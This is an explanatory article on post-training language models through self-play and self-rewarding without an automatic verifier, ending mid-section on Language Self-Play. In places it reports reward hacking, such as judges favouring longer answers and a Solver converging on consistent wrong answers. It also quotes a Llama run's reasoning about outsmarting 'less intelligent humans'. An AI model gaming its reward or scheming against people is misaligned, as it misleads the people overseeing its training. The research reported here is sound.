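# Training language models on self-generated tasks without an automatic verifier

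## How models train on their own tasks, and what the verifier does

A large language model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing. Developers then train it further in a stage called post-training. The model attempts tasks, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. People have usually supplied the tasks, and the scores have usually been based on people's judgments or recorded preferences. In self-play training, the model also writes the tasks. The name comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which improved by playing against themselves.

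Self-play is simplest where there is a verifier, meaning a program or fixed rule that decides whether an answer is correct without anyone's judgment. For example, a program can check a prediction of what a piece of Python code prints by running the code. Letters of condolence, stories, advice and most conversation are open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable answers and no rule that can check them. A model that trains on these tasks has to get its reward from another source, usually a model's judgment. How well that can work depends on what the verifier does in self-play, which is easiest to see in a system that used one for everything.

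### The propose-and-solve loop

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, May 2025) describes a system called the Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model writes tasks as the Proposer and attempts them as the Solver. Training rewards the model for both roles.

Every task comes from a triplet: a program, an input, and the output that the program returns for that input. Take a program that sorts a list and returns the second element. Given [5, 2, 9], it returns 5. Hiding one part of the triplet makes a puzzle:

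- Deduction hides the output. The Solver reads the program and the input and predicts what comes out.
- Abduction hides the input. Any input that yields the known output counts, so [1, 5, 8] is as good an answer as [5, 2, 9].
- Induction hides the program. The Solver sees half of a set of input-output pairs, plus a short message about the program, and must write code that also works on the other half.

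The Proposer never writes the answers to its tasks. For deduction and abduction, it supplies a program and an input. For induction, it takes an existing program and supplies new inputs and the message. A code executor (here, Python) runs the program and records the output. The executor accepts a proposal only if the program runs without an error, returns something, avoids a list of risky packages, and returns the same output on two separate runs. Accepted proposals go into a buffer of past tasks. The next time the Proposer writes a task, it gets a few of these and an instruction to write something different.

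Scoring the Solver is then easy. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs half a point, and a badly formatted one costs a full point. The Proposer's reward takes one more step. The Solver attempts the new task several times, and if *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the Proposer earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

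Suppose the Solver makes eight attempts. If two succeed, the Proposer's reward is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. If seven succeed, it is 0.125. If all eight succeed, or none do, the reward is zero, because the Solver has nothing to learn from a task it always or never gets right. The reward is highest (0.875) when the Solver succeeds exactly once, so it pushes the Proposer toward the hardest tasks that are still possible, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty. Pushing the Proposer toward such tasks is reasonable only if there is a reliable way to distinguish hard tasks from impossible ones.

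Training with this method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated examples. Training the Proposer had a fairly small effect. When Zhao and colleagues only prompted the Proposer and trained the Solver alone, a 7-billion-parameter model's overall average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the past examples that the Proposer sees lowered the average more, by about three points.

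"Zero data" in the paper's subtitle needs qualification, because the base model had already learned from human text and code, and the researchers chose the three task types, wrote the prompts and supplied a first triplet (a program that returns its input unchanged). The executor also checks only the final answer, so even a perfect check leaves the model's reasoning unchecked. For example, in runs on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues found several worrying passages of reasoning, including one about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". A few passages from one base model are not enough to show that the training caused them.

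### Three jobs for one program

The executor does three separate things in this loop. It keeps invalid tasks out of the training pool, scores answers, and counts successes to measure how hard a task is for the current Solver. The Proposer's reward depends only on this measure of difficulty.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested these jobs separately by switching task screening on and off independently of the rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs that it wrote itself. Before training, the model got about 14% of test problems right. With screening on and the executor used for both rewards, accuracy reached 71%. With screening on but the executor removed from the rewards, accuracy still reached 67%. In that setup, the Solver's reward increased with how much its answer agreed with its other answers to the same task,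 and the Proposer's reward used the output that the Proposer had claimed. With screening off, every run ended below 1%, including the one in which the executor still graded every answer.

Even correct grading does not prevent failure without screening, because the Proposer fills the pool with programs whose output depends on a random hash order, on how the machine displays decimals, or on side effects. The "correct" answer to such a program is partly accidental, and rewarding it teaches nothing. In the runs that rewarded agreement, the Solver instead learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within roughly 200 steps, its reward was close to the maximum while its accuracy was close to zero. Ambiguous tasks made this worse, since agreement is easiest to reach on them.

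A second experiment helps separate the two failures. Pu and colleagues repeated the runs in a tiny made-up programming language in which every valid expression gives exactly one integer. The runs with executor grading stayed near their starting accuracy of 53% even without screening, ending at 50% and 58%, while the runs that rewarded agreement fell to 38% and 18%. So screening provides tasks with definite answers, and a language that guarantees definite answers can partly replace screening.

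Pu and colleagues conclude that the choice of what enters the pool matters more than the choice of reward. Their results support this for code, though the margin for error is small. When they let in 5% of the programs that failed screening, test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between the Solver's reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. When they let in 40%, test accuracy was 0.4%. These results offer little encouragement for tasks without a verifier, because the screen that made the agreement reward usable ran the code and was therefore a verifier itself.

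Suppose the Proposer writes the task "Write a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died." Running the request doesn't show whether it is well posed, and there is no answer key to compare the letter with. Since no letter counts as solved or unsolved, there is no success rate, and the Proposer's reward can't be calculated. Career advice is, if anything, harder, because two good advisers could give opposite answers. The question "Should I leave nursing to retrain as a teacher?" also omits the person's savings, family and temperament, and someone has to judge whether that makes it a bad task or just a normal question.

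Without a verifier, all three jobs go undone, and most researchers have stayed in domains where one is available. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) surveyed existing self-play studies by domain in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a paper that mainly argues for new research directions. They found that the studies were concentrated in verifiable domains and that unverifiable ones were underexplored. The effect on task difficulty is perhaps the least obvious of the three losses. Yu and colleagues point out that without a success rate, the Proposer has no measure of what the Solver can handle, so its tasks may swing between trivial prompts and ones too hard to give a usable signal.

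### A vote in place of the executor

The best-known way to do without an executor is to take a vote among the Solver's own answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of one base model, a Proposer (which the paper calls the Challenger) and a Solver, and trains them in turn, freezing each while the other learns. The Proposer writes mathematics questions. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, which the system then treats as correct.

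The same vote also measures difficulty. If *p* is the share of answers that match the label, the Proposer receives a reward of 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, less a penalty for repeating itself. A five-to-five split gives the full 1, while nine matches out of ten give 0.2. The vote also screens tasks. From 8,000 candidate questions, only those with three to seven matching answers go into the Solver's training set. R-Zero therefore uses one signal to replace all three of the executor's jobs, so an error in the vote affects all three. The screening also removes questions on which eight or more answers agree, though their labels are probably right most often.

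R-Zero still improved its models. Three rounds raised the average of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks. The labels got worse along the way. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each round and checked the voted labels against answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that they assumed to be always right:

| Round | Voted labels that matched GPT-4o | First-round Solver's accuracy on the same questions |
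|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 59% |
| 2 | 69% | 53% |
| 3 | 63% | 47% |

The values in the right-hand column fall even though the Solver is fixed, which suggests that the questions were getting harder. GPT-4o presumably makes more mistakes on harder questions too, so its errors may account for some of the drop in label accuracy, though we can't tell how much. But the 16-point drop is much larger than chance would produce in samples of 200, and we would expect label accuracy to fall when the Proposer is rewarded for finding questions that split the vote.

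In longer runs, performance eventually declined at every model size. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for three rounds. Without screening, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 26.7 on general reasoning tests instead of 31.2, close to the untrained model's 26.3.

*Tempo-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for questions about video, allows a more direct check on voting because a program computes the true answer to each question. The majority among eight sampled answers was wrong for 56.8% of questions with a 4-billion-parameter model and 48.2% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Requiring unanimity would not have fixed this, because all eight answers agreed on the same wrong option for 21.3% of the smaller model's questions.

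A vote on a mathematics question has a clear meaning because two answers either match or don't. *Self-Questioning Language Models* describes a similar loop that votes on arithmetic and algebra but uses unit tests, small programs that check other programs, for code. If the task is the condolence letter, ten samples give ten different letters, and each gets one vote. The share is then 0.1 for every such task, so R-Zero's Proposer always earns 0.2 before any repetition penalty. The screening rule, which needs at least three matches, rejects every task, so the Solver would never get a training example. Huang and colleagues list creative writing and dialogue among the tasks that their method does not readily extend to.

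One fix is to count similar answers as votes for each other. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 answers, converts each into a vector that represents its meaning, discards outliers, and scores each remaining answer by its average similarity to the rest. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one in a training pair, and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The paper tests this method on translation and summarization, with existing texts as tasks. Some gains were large. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 33.9 to 42.6 on a standard measure of news summaries, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 45.5 on the same test both before and after training.

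Ranking answers by their similarity to one another suits translation and summarization, because the source text limits how much two good answers can differ. It suits open-ended writing less well, because similarity measures how common an answer is, which can be quite different from how good it is. If a model writes several condolence letters, for example, the most typical one ranks highest, and one that recalls a particular kindness of the dead man might well rank last and become the example the model is trained to avoid.

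### From scores to training

An algorithm has to use the score to update the model, whatever produces the score. Systems built for open-ended tasks mostly use a few standard parts.

A reward model is a separate network that gives an answer a numerical score. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher, and the language model then trains to raise its score. A reward model can score a condolence letter, but it learned from a limited set of comparisons, and Yu and colleagues note that this often teaches stylistic habits more than quality. If length tends to go with high scores, for example, the language model can write longer answers without writing better ones. Raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

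Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which R-Zero uses, samples a group of answers to one task and compares each with the group. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, gives the advantage of answer *i*, meaning how strongly training should push toward or away from it, as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where *r* is the reward and *G* is the number of answers in the group. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all four earn the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

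This matters a lot once a judge (the model that scores answers when there is no verifier) replaces the executor. If the judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, subtracting the mean removes the error. But if it slightly favors one kind of answer, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify that bias. Scores of 7.1, 7, 7 and 7 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a tenth of a point, which may be noise or a bias toward bullet points, affects training as strongly as the difference between right and wrong.

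To stop a model from chasing the reward too far, developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy from before the training. GRPO puts this penalty in its training loss. Its usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the model's probabilities for different answers move away from the reference model's, and a coefficient β sets its weight. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal result of this trade-off: the trained model should produce an answer *y* to task *x* with probability proportional to

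$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0, the trained model should be about 2.7 times as likely to produce the first as the second at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. The penalty limits how far a reward can shift the model from the reference, and it does so in the same way whether the reward is good or flawed.

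Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a language model can train directly on preference pairs, each made of two answers to one task with one labelled better. For a preferred answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}\right)$$

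where π is the model in training and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. At the start the two models are identical and the loss is about 0.69. With β = 0.1, if the log-probability of the preferred answer rises by 2 and that of the rejected one falls by 3, the loss drops to about 0.47. The formula has no place for how much better one answer is, or for whether the label is right. That makes DPO convenient when a model's own judgment supplies the pairs, as in the self-rewarding systems that came first, and it also means that the model learns a mistaken label as readily as a correct one.

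### How open-ended benchmarks get their scores

Researchers who train a model without a verifier also lack one when they test whether the training worked. For open-ended tasks, the grader is usually another language model.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. In its widely used second version, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. GPT-4 Turbo tended to choose longer answers, so the developers added a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the share would be if both answers were equally long. Arena-Hard works similarly, using 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In creative writing tests, a strong model generally rates stories against broad criteria or chooses between two of them.

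HealthBench, from OpenAI, leaves less to the grader's judgment. For each of its 5,000 health conversations, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as advising emergency care when the symptoms call for it. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and the points for those criteria add up to its score.

Yu and colleagues tested whether a rubric helps models grade, using nine models and 150 pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a grader. Without a rubric, GPT-5.1 picked the better answer 54% of the time, barely above guessing, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 36% of the time. With a rubric, they reached 75%. All nine models improved with a rubric, but most still got at least a fifth of the pairs wrong. The sample is small. Yu and colleagues also chose the pairs to be misleading, so ordinary grading is surely more accurate than this.

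IFEval does not use a judge. Its roughly 500 prompts contain instructions that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or using no commas, so its scores are reproducible and don't depend on a grader's taste. This makes it a useful control. If a model learns to write long, tidy answers because the judge used in training favors them, that habit may raise its AlpacaEval score, but it will raise its IFEval score only if it happens to satisfy an instruction. However, IFEval measures very little of what makes an answer good, since a 401-word answer with no commas would pass both of these example checks regardless of its content.

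## A model that scores its own answers: Self-Rewarding Language Models

The most direct substitute for a verifier is the model itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on open-ended tasks using the scores it gave its own answers. This is a self-judged reward, meaning it is computed from the judgment of the model in training or of a frozen copy of it. Developers usually freeze a reward model before using it, so it can't improve alongside the language model. Yuan and colleagues hoped that if one model both answered and judged, training would improve both skills. Meta-Rewarding, CREAM and Temporal Self-Rewarding are later attempts to repair this method.

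### One round, step by step

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, before any post-training. They gave it two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts with answers that people ranked:

- 3,200 prompts, each with a top-ranked human answer, to teach the model to follow instructions.
- 1,630 examples of grading. Open Assistant has rankings but no written assessments, so a model trained on the 3,200 answers wrote assessments with scores. Yuan and colleagues kept those whose scores matched the order of the human rankings.

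The model first learned to imitate both sets. Each round of self-rewarding then had five steps:

1. A model reads eight example prompts, six of them from the human set, and writes a new one. Filters on similarity, keywords and length remove some of the results.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each new prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, three times, and the three scores are averaged.
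4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become a preference pair. If all four tie, the prompt yields no pair.
5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

Under the scoring prompt, an answer can earn up to five points: for being relevant, covering much of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being clear and well organized in the voice of an AI assistant, and showing expert quality. Suppose four condolence letters receive average scores of 4.33, 4, 3.67 and 3. Training uses only the first and last letters, pushing the model toward the first and away from the last.

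The wording of this prompt strongly affects how often the model agrees with human rankings. Yuan and colleagues also tried a prompt that described five levels of quality instead of five points to add up. The model trained on the 3,200 answers agreed with human rankings on 26.6% of pairs with that prompt, compared with 65.1% with the additive one. The researchers' choice of prompt is therefore another human input, since it changes how well the model judges answers.

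Despite its name, the loop also relied on outside models. In the main experiments, the Proposer was a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained on more than a million human annotations. In a check with 30 prompts, the self-rewarding models could also write new tasks, though the later models often went on to answer them. Claude 2, an Anthropic model, compared successive checkpoints to help decide when to stop training.

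The judge takes over only one of the executor's three jobs, scoring. Simple filters screen the tasks, and nothing measures their difficulty. The Proposer is frozen and receives no reward, which keeps it from learning to write tasks that exploit the judge but also from adapting to the Solver.

### What improved and what did not

The paper counts the model trained only on the human examples as its first iteration, so its three iterations include two rounds of self-rewarding. MT-Bench, in the last two columns, is a set of conversational questions, and GPT-4 grades the model's answers out of 10.

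| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) | MT-Bench: mathematics, code, reasoning | MT-Bench: writing, humanities and others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 1 (human examples only) | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 3.83 | 8.55 |
| Iteration 2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 4.05 | 8.79 |
| Iteration 3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 4.17 | 9.10 |

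In early 2024, the model's 20.44% win rate put it ahead of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4. Those comparisons are now out of date, but the pattern across the rounds is still informative.

Answers more than doubled in length, and these win rates are not adjusted for length, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4's bias toward long answers. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and ranked the models in the same order. This is useful evidence that the answers improved, although people can also favor long answers.

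The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. Before the model saw any grading examples, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Training on grading examples derived from human rankings raised this by 13.6 percentage points, and two rounds of self-rewarding added another 3.0. The test set had only 541 examples.

The gains also varied by task. Role-play rose from 7.65 to 8.73 on MT-Bench, and writing from 9.10 to 9.58. On AlpacaEval, mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that the Open Assistant prompts contain little reasoning. Accuracy fell on several tests with fixed answers, including ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions (from 78.1% to 72.4%), and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems (from 60.3% to 57.7%). Yuan and colleagues describe performance on such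 tests as roughly maintained, but the drop on ARC-Easy seems too large for that description.

Two experiments show that the loop depended on both the grading examples and the rejected answers. Without the grading examples, the judge often did not follow the required format or gave almost everything a 4. The two rounds then produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs, instead of 3,964 and 6,942, and the resulting models performed far worse than those trained with the examples. In the other experiment, Yuan and colleagues dropped the rejected answers and trained the model to imitate 11,254 answers that had scored a perfect 5. This did not improve the model, which won 29% of comparisons with the starting model and lost 30%.

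### Why a model can learn from its own judgment

One possible reason a model can learn from scoring its own answers is that judging can be easier than writing, even when the same model does both. Someone who could not write a good condolence letter may still be able to tell which of two is kinder.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found clear evidence of this for factual knowledge. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it. They distinguish this factual gap from an aesthetic one, which is hard to measure objectively. Writing letters and stories is closer to the aesthetic case. They also found that when a fact changed, models produced the new answer but often still accepted the old one. If the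 same happens in self-rewarding, a model acting as judge might keep approving answers it has learned not to give.

Sampling several answers helps too, because some will be better than others. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) finds that picking an answer by majority vote can be enough to beat the accuracy of a single sample. For example, if a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right about 65% of the time. A majority vote can't choose between letters, so a self-rewarding model has to use its judge to pick one.

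Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure what the judge contributes. Their generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap} = J(\text{answers after the judge's selection}) - J(\text{all answers}),$$

where *J* is average quality. Suppose 40 of a model's 100 answers are good, and the judge accepts 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad. It accepts 32 good answers and 18 bad ones, so 64% of the selected answers are good and the gap is 24 points. If it accepted good and bad answers equally often, the gap would be zero, and training on its selection would teach nothing useful.

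Improvement therefore requires answers that vary in quality, a judge that can tell better answers from worse ones, and training that makes the model reproduce the better ones. Song and colleagues found that almost no method of judging gave small models such as Llama 2 7B a positive gap on mathematics problems, even though the models solved some of the problems. Most models also gained nothing on tasks that required recalling information or reasoning beyond their ability. Where there was a gap, it shrank to zero within a few rounds, regardless of the model's size, and the answers became less varied. Song and colleagues used tasks with known answers so they could measure the gap. For open-ended tasks, we have to infer it from benchmark scores that another model assigns.

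*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, but its reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to an answer. Training on that reward raises the probability of answers that were already likely. The guarantees don't directly apply to the method of Yuan and colleagues, where the model scores answers through written judgments, which can favor an unlikely answer.

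### Meta-Rewarding: training the judge

In the original method, every training pair consists of two answers, so nothing trains the model's judging directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the method's quick plateau to this, and has the model judge its own judgments as well.

The experiments start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was already post-trained, and add the human-ranked grading examples from Yuan and colleagues. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer 11 times. It then acts as a meta-judge for the answer whose scores vary most, reading two of the judgments at a time and deciding which applies the scoring prompt more accurately. It compares each pair in both orders to reduce any preference for the judgment shown first. The best and worst judgments become a preference pair, and DPO trains the model on answer pairs and judgment pairs together.

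The method also limits answer length. If scores range from 3 to 5, a setting of 0.1 means that the method treats all answers scoring between 4.8 and 5 as equally good and prefers the shortest. It rejects the longest answer scoring between 3 and 3.2.

After four rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same limit on length reached 35.5%, so the meta-judge accounts for about 4 of the 16.5 points. On Arena-Hard, the model's score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%, compared with 27.3% for ordinary self-rewarding. That difference is within the margin of error of about two points either way for each score.

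The judge itself improved very little by the end. The original model agreed with GPT-4 on 56.0% of 170 pairs of answers, compared with 57.4% after four rounds of Meta-Rewarding and 53.0% after four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. When each judge instead picked its own best and worst answers for GPT-4 to check, the two methods tied at about 64%. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last.

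The meta-judge also became more biased toward high scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it initially preferred the higher one 63% of the time, but after one round of training it did so 97.7% of the time. This bias mostly trains the judge to give higher scores, and the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, leaving less room to separate good answers from better ones. The meta-judge's preference for the judgment shown first grew as well. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* names the remaining position bias as an obstacle to going further. The added layer of self-judgment had the same problem as the layer below it, because nothing outside the model checked the meta-judge. Later systems train the judge on labels that it did not produce.

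### CREAM: discounting doubtful labels

DPO requires a winner and a loser in each pair of answers, even when the two are equally good. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that self-rewarding goes wrong on such pairs because the model picks a winner almost at random, trains on the label as if it were certain, and carries the error into the next round.

Their remedy compares two successive versions of the model. Both rank the same five answers to a prompt. If they agree on the order of eight of the ten possible pairs, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. CREAM converts this to a consistency rate, *C* = (τ + 1)/2, here 0.8, and averages the rate over all prompts. It then trains on each pair in both directions:

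$$C \cdot L(\text{chosen over rejected}) + (1 - C) \cdot L(\text{rejected over chosen}),$$

where *L* is the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO always rewards more confidence in the label. With *C* = 0.8, the loss is lowest when the model is 80% confident.

CREAM scores an answer by how much more likely the current model is to produce it than the initial model was, instead of asking the model for a written judgment. Wang and colleagues chose this because models with about 7 billion parameters judged answers poorly in writing, and training on their written scores made results worse from the first round. Researchers call both approaches self-rewarding; *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), for example, uses each as a baseline.

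The table gives average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and mathematics questions. Both methods start from the same model, trained on about 3,400 human-written examples.

| Base model and stage | Ordinary self-rewarding | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, before self-rewarding | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3, after two rounds | 80.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3, after five rounds | 68.6 | 82.7 |
| Llama 2, before self-rewarding | 49.4 | 49.4 |
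| Llama 2, after two rounds | 40.1 | 50.5 |

The more striking result is that Llama 2 lost nine points in two rounds of ordinary self-rewarding. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that a model of this size and family had no useful gap. CREAM prevented the decline, but a simple penalty on large changes from the reference model also prevented most of it, leaving Llama 2 at 48.1.

CREAM may also not work quite as intended. Because it averages the consistency rate over all prompts, it discounts every label in a round equally, including reliable ones. In the first round the average was only 0.39, so the formula gave more weight to the reversed labels than to the originals. Wang and colleagues consider that rate acceptable, but it is hard to reconcile with trusting the original ranking over the reversed one.

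Consistent judgments can also be wrong. If both versions of a model favor long letters, they will agree, and CREAM will treat the shared bias as a sign of reliability. The five test sets would not reveal this because they have fixed answers. GPT-4o did prefer CREAM's answers to those of ordinary self-rewarding in direct comparisons, but it may share the bias.

### Temporal Self-Rewarding: keeping the two answers apart

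In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. As a model improves, its worst answer improves along with its best. Over four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B, the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to about a ninth of its original size. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more alike.

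The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how training changes the model, shows why this matters. For a chosen answer *w* and a rejected answer *l*, it is

$$-\beta\,\bigl(1 - \sigma(\hat r)\bigr)\,\bigl(\nabla \log \pi(w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(l \mid x)\bigr),$$

where $\hat r$ measures how far the model already favors the chosen answer, relative to the reference model. The last bracket contains the change that would make *w* more likely, minus the change that would make *l* more likely. If the answers are close paraphrases, these changes are nearly the same and cancel out. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, the size of this bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the two internal representations.

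This complements CREAM's diagnosis. When two condolence letters are equally good, the label that prefers one of them is almost random. If the letters are nearly identical, training on that label with DPO changes the model little, but if they are very different, it still changes the model in a direction that depends on the label.

Temporal Self-Rewarding widens the contrast between chosen and rejected answers by using older and newer versions of the model. For each prompt, the current and initial models write seven answers each, and the current model scores all 14. The highest-scoring of its own seven becomes the chosen answer, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of these above the chosen answer, the new answer replaces it. The current model then trains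 on the revised pairs.

Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with similar computation. With length control, the rates were 27.9% and 19.9%. Most of the gain came from the older answers. Using them without the future model gave 29.1%, or 25.7% with length control, although that took four rounds instead of two. The advantage over ordinary self-rewarding was large for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, at 35.9% compared with 18.1%, but small for Llama 3.1 70B, at 33.7% compared with 32.9%. In the abstract of its version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* also reports benefits in reinforcement learning on mathematics.

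Comparing new answers with old ones also teaches the model any other differences between them, including length. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method raised the ordinary win rate from 3.4% to 8.2%, but the length-controlled win rate only from 3.37% to 3.41%. Most of this gain most likely came from longer answers.

A stronger contrast doesn't make the judge more accurate, either. When Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own scores with those of AutoJ-13B, a judge with 13 billion parameters, both ordinary and Temporal Self-Rewarding did significantly better. A 6-billion-parameter version of the same judge gave results similar to self-judging. An outside judge doesn't always help, though. In the Meta-Rewarding experiments, a 34-billion-parameter reward model did worse than the model's own judgment in the first round, possibly because it favored long answers. Wang and colleagues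 also say their method can't help where ordinary self-rewarding produces no improvement, because it can only amplify a signal the judge already provides.

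## Self-play on instructions: Meta's Language Self-Play

Yuan and colleagues kept their Proposer frozen, so its tasks never adapted to what the Solver could do. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, trained the Proposer as well. They used one model for both roles. As Proposer, it writes instructions, and training rewards it for those it then answers badly as Solver. A separate reward model scores the answers, so the method needs neither a verifier nor existing prompts.

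Other researchers tried a similar game in 2024 in *Evolving Alignment via Asymmetric Self-Play*, where a "creator" uses reward signals to decide which prompts to write for a solver. On Arena-Hard, this raised the win rate of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model trained with DPO, from 51.6% to 60.1%, so adapting the tasks to the solver can evidently help a lot. Language Self-Play (LSP) goes further by having the model write its tasks from scratch.

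### One model on both sides

The two roles play a minimax game, in which one player tries to minimize the number that the other tries to maximize. Here the number is the expected reward *R* for an answer *a* to a task *q*:

$$\min_{\pi_{\text{Proposer}}}\; \max_{\pi_{\text{Solver}}}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(q, a)]$$

The Proposer and the Solver share the same weights. The model acts as the Proposer when given a long prompt to write a single input to "stress-test" another language model. The input may be easy, hard or "simply noisy", but it must not contain hints or requests for something a language model can't do. As the Solver, the model receives only the task.

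Sharing the weights saves memory, and Kuba and colleagues hoped it would also avoid the instability common when two networks train against each other. But sharing may hurt performance. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play in executable environments, notes that R-Zero worked better with two separately trained copies than with one shared model.

In each step, the Proposer writes several tasks and the Solver answers each one several times. The Solver's advantage for an answer is its score minus the mean score for that task. The Proposer's reward for a task is the negative of the same mean, and its advantage is that reward minus its average over all the tasks. Suppose there are two tasks with three answers each:

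| Task | Answer scores | Mean score | Solver's advantages | Proposer's reward | Proposer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A letter of condolence | 8, 7, 6 | 7 | +1, 0, −1 | −7 | −2 |
| A wedding toast for a couple the speaker has never met | 5, 2, 2 | 3 | +2, −1, −1 | −3 | +2 |

Training makes the first answer to each task more likely. It also makes the Proposer more likely to write tasks like the toast and less likely to write ones like the letter. The method adds the two losses, using a coefficient to set the Proposer's weight, and applies a single update to the shared model. Unlike standard GRPO, it doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a gap of a tenth of a point between answers stays a tenth of a point.

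### How the game can decay

Kuba and colleagues call this purely adversarial version LSP-Zero, where "Zero" stands for zero-sum, because whatever one player gains, the other loses. Unlike the Proposer in Absolute Zero, which got no reward for a task that the Solver never solved, the Proposer in LSP-Zero gets more reward the worse the answers are. It can easily get bad answers by writing a request that makes no sense.

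The main defense is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which here applies to both roles. The reference model would almost never produce a string of gibberish, so a Proposer that writes one receives a large penalty.

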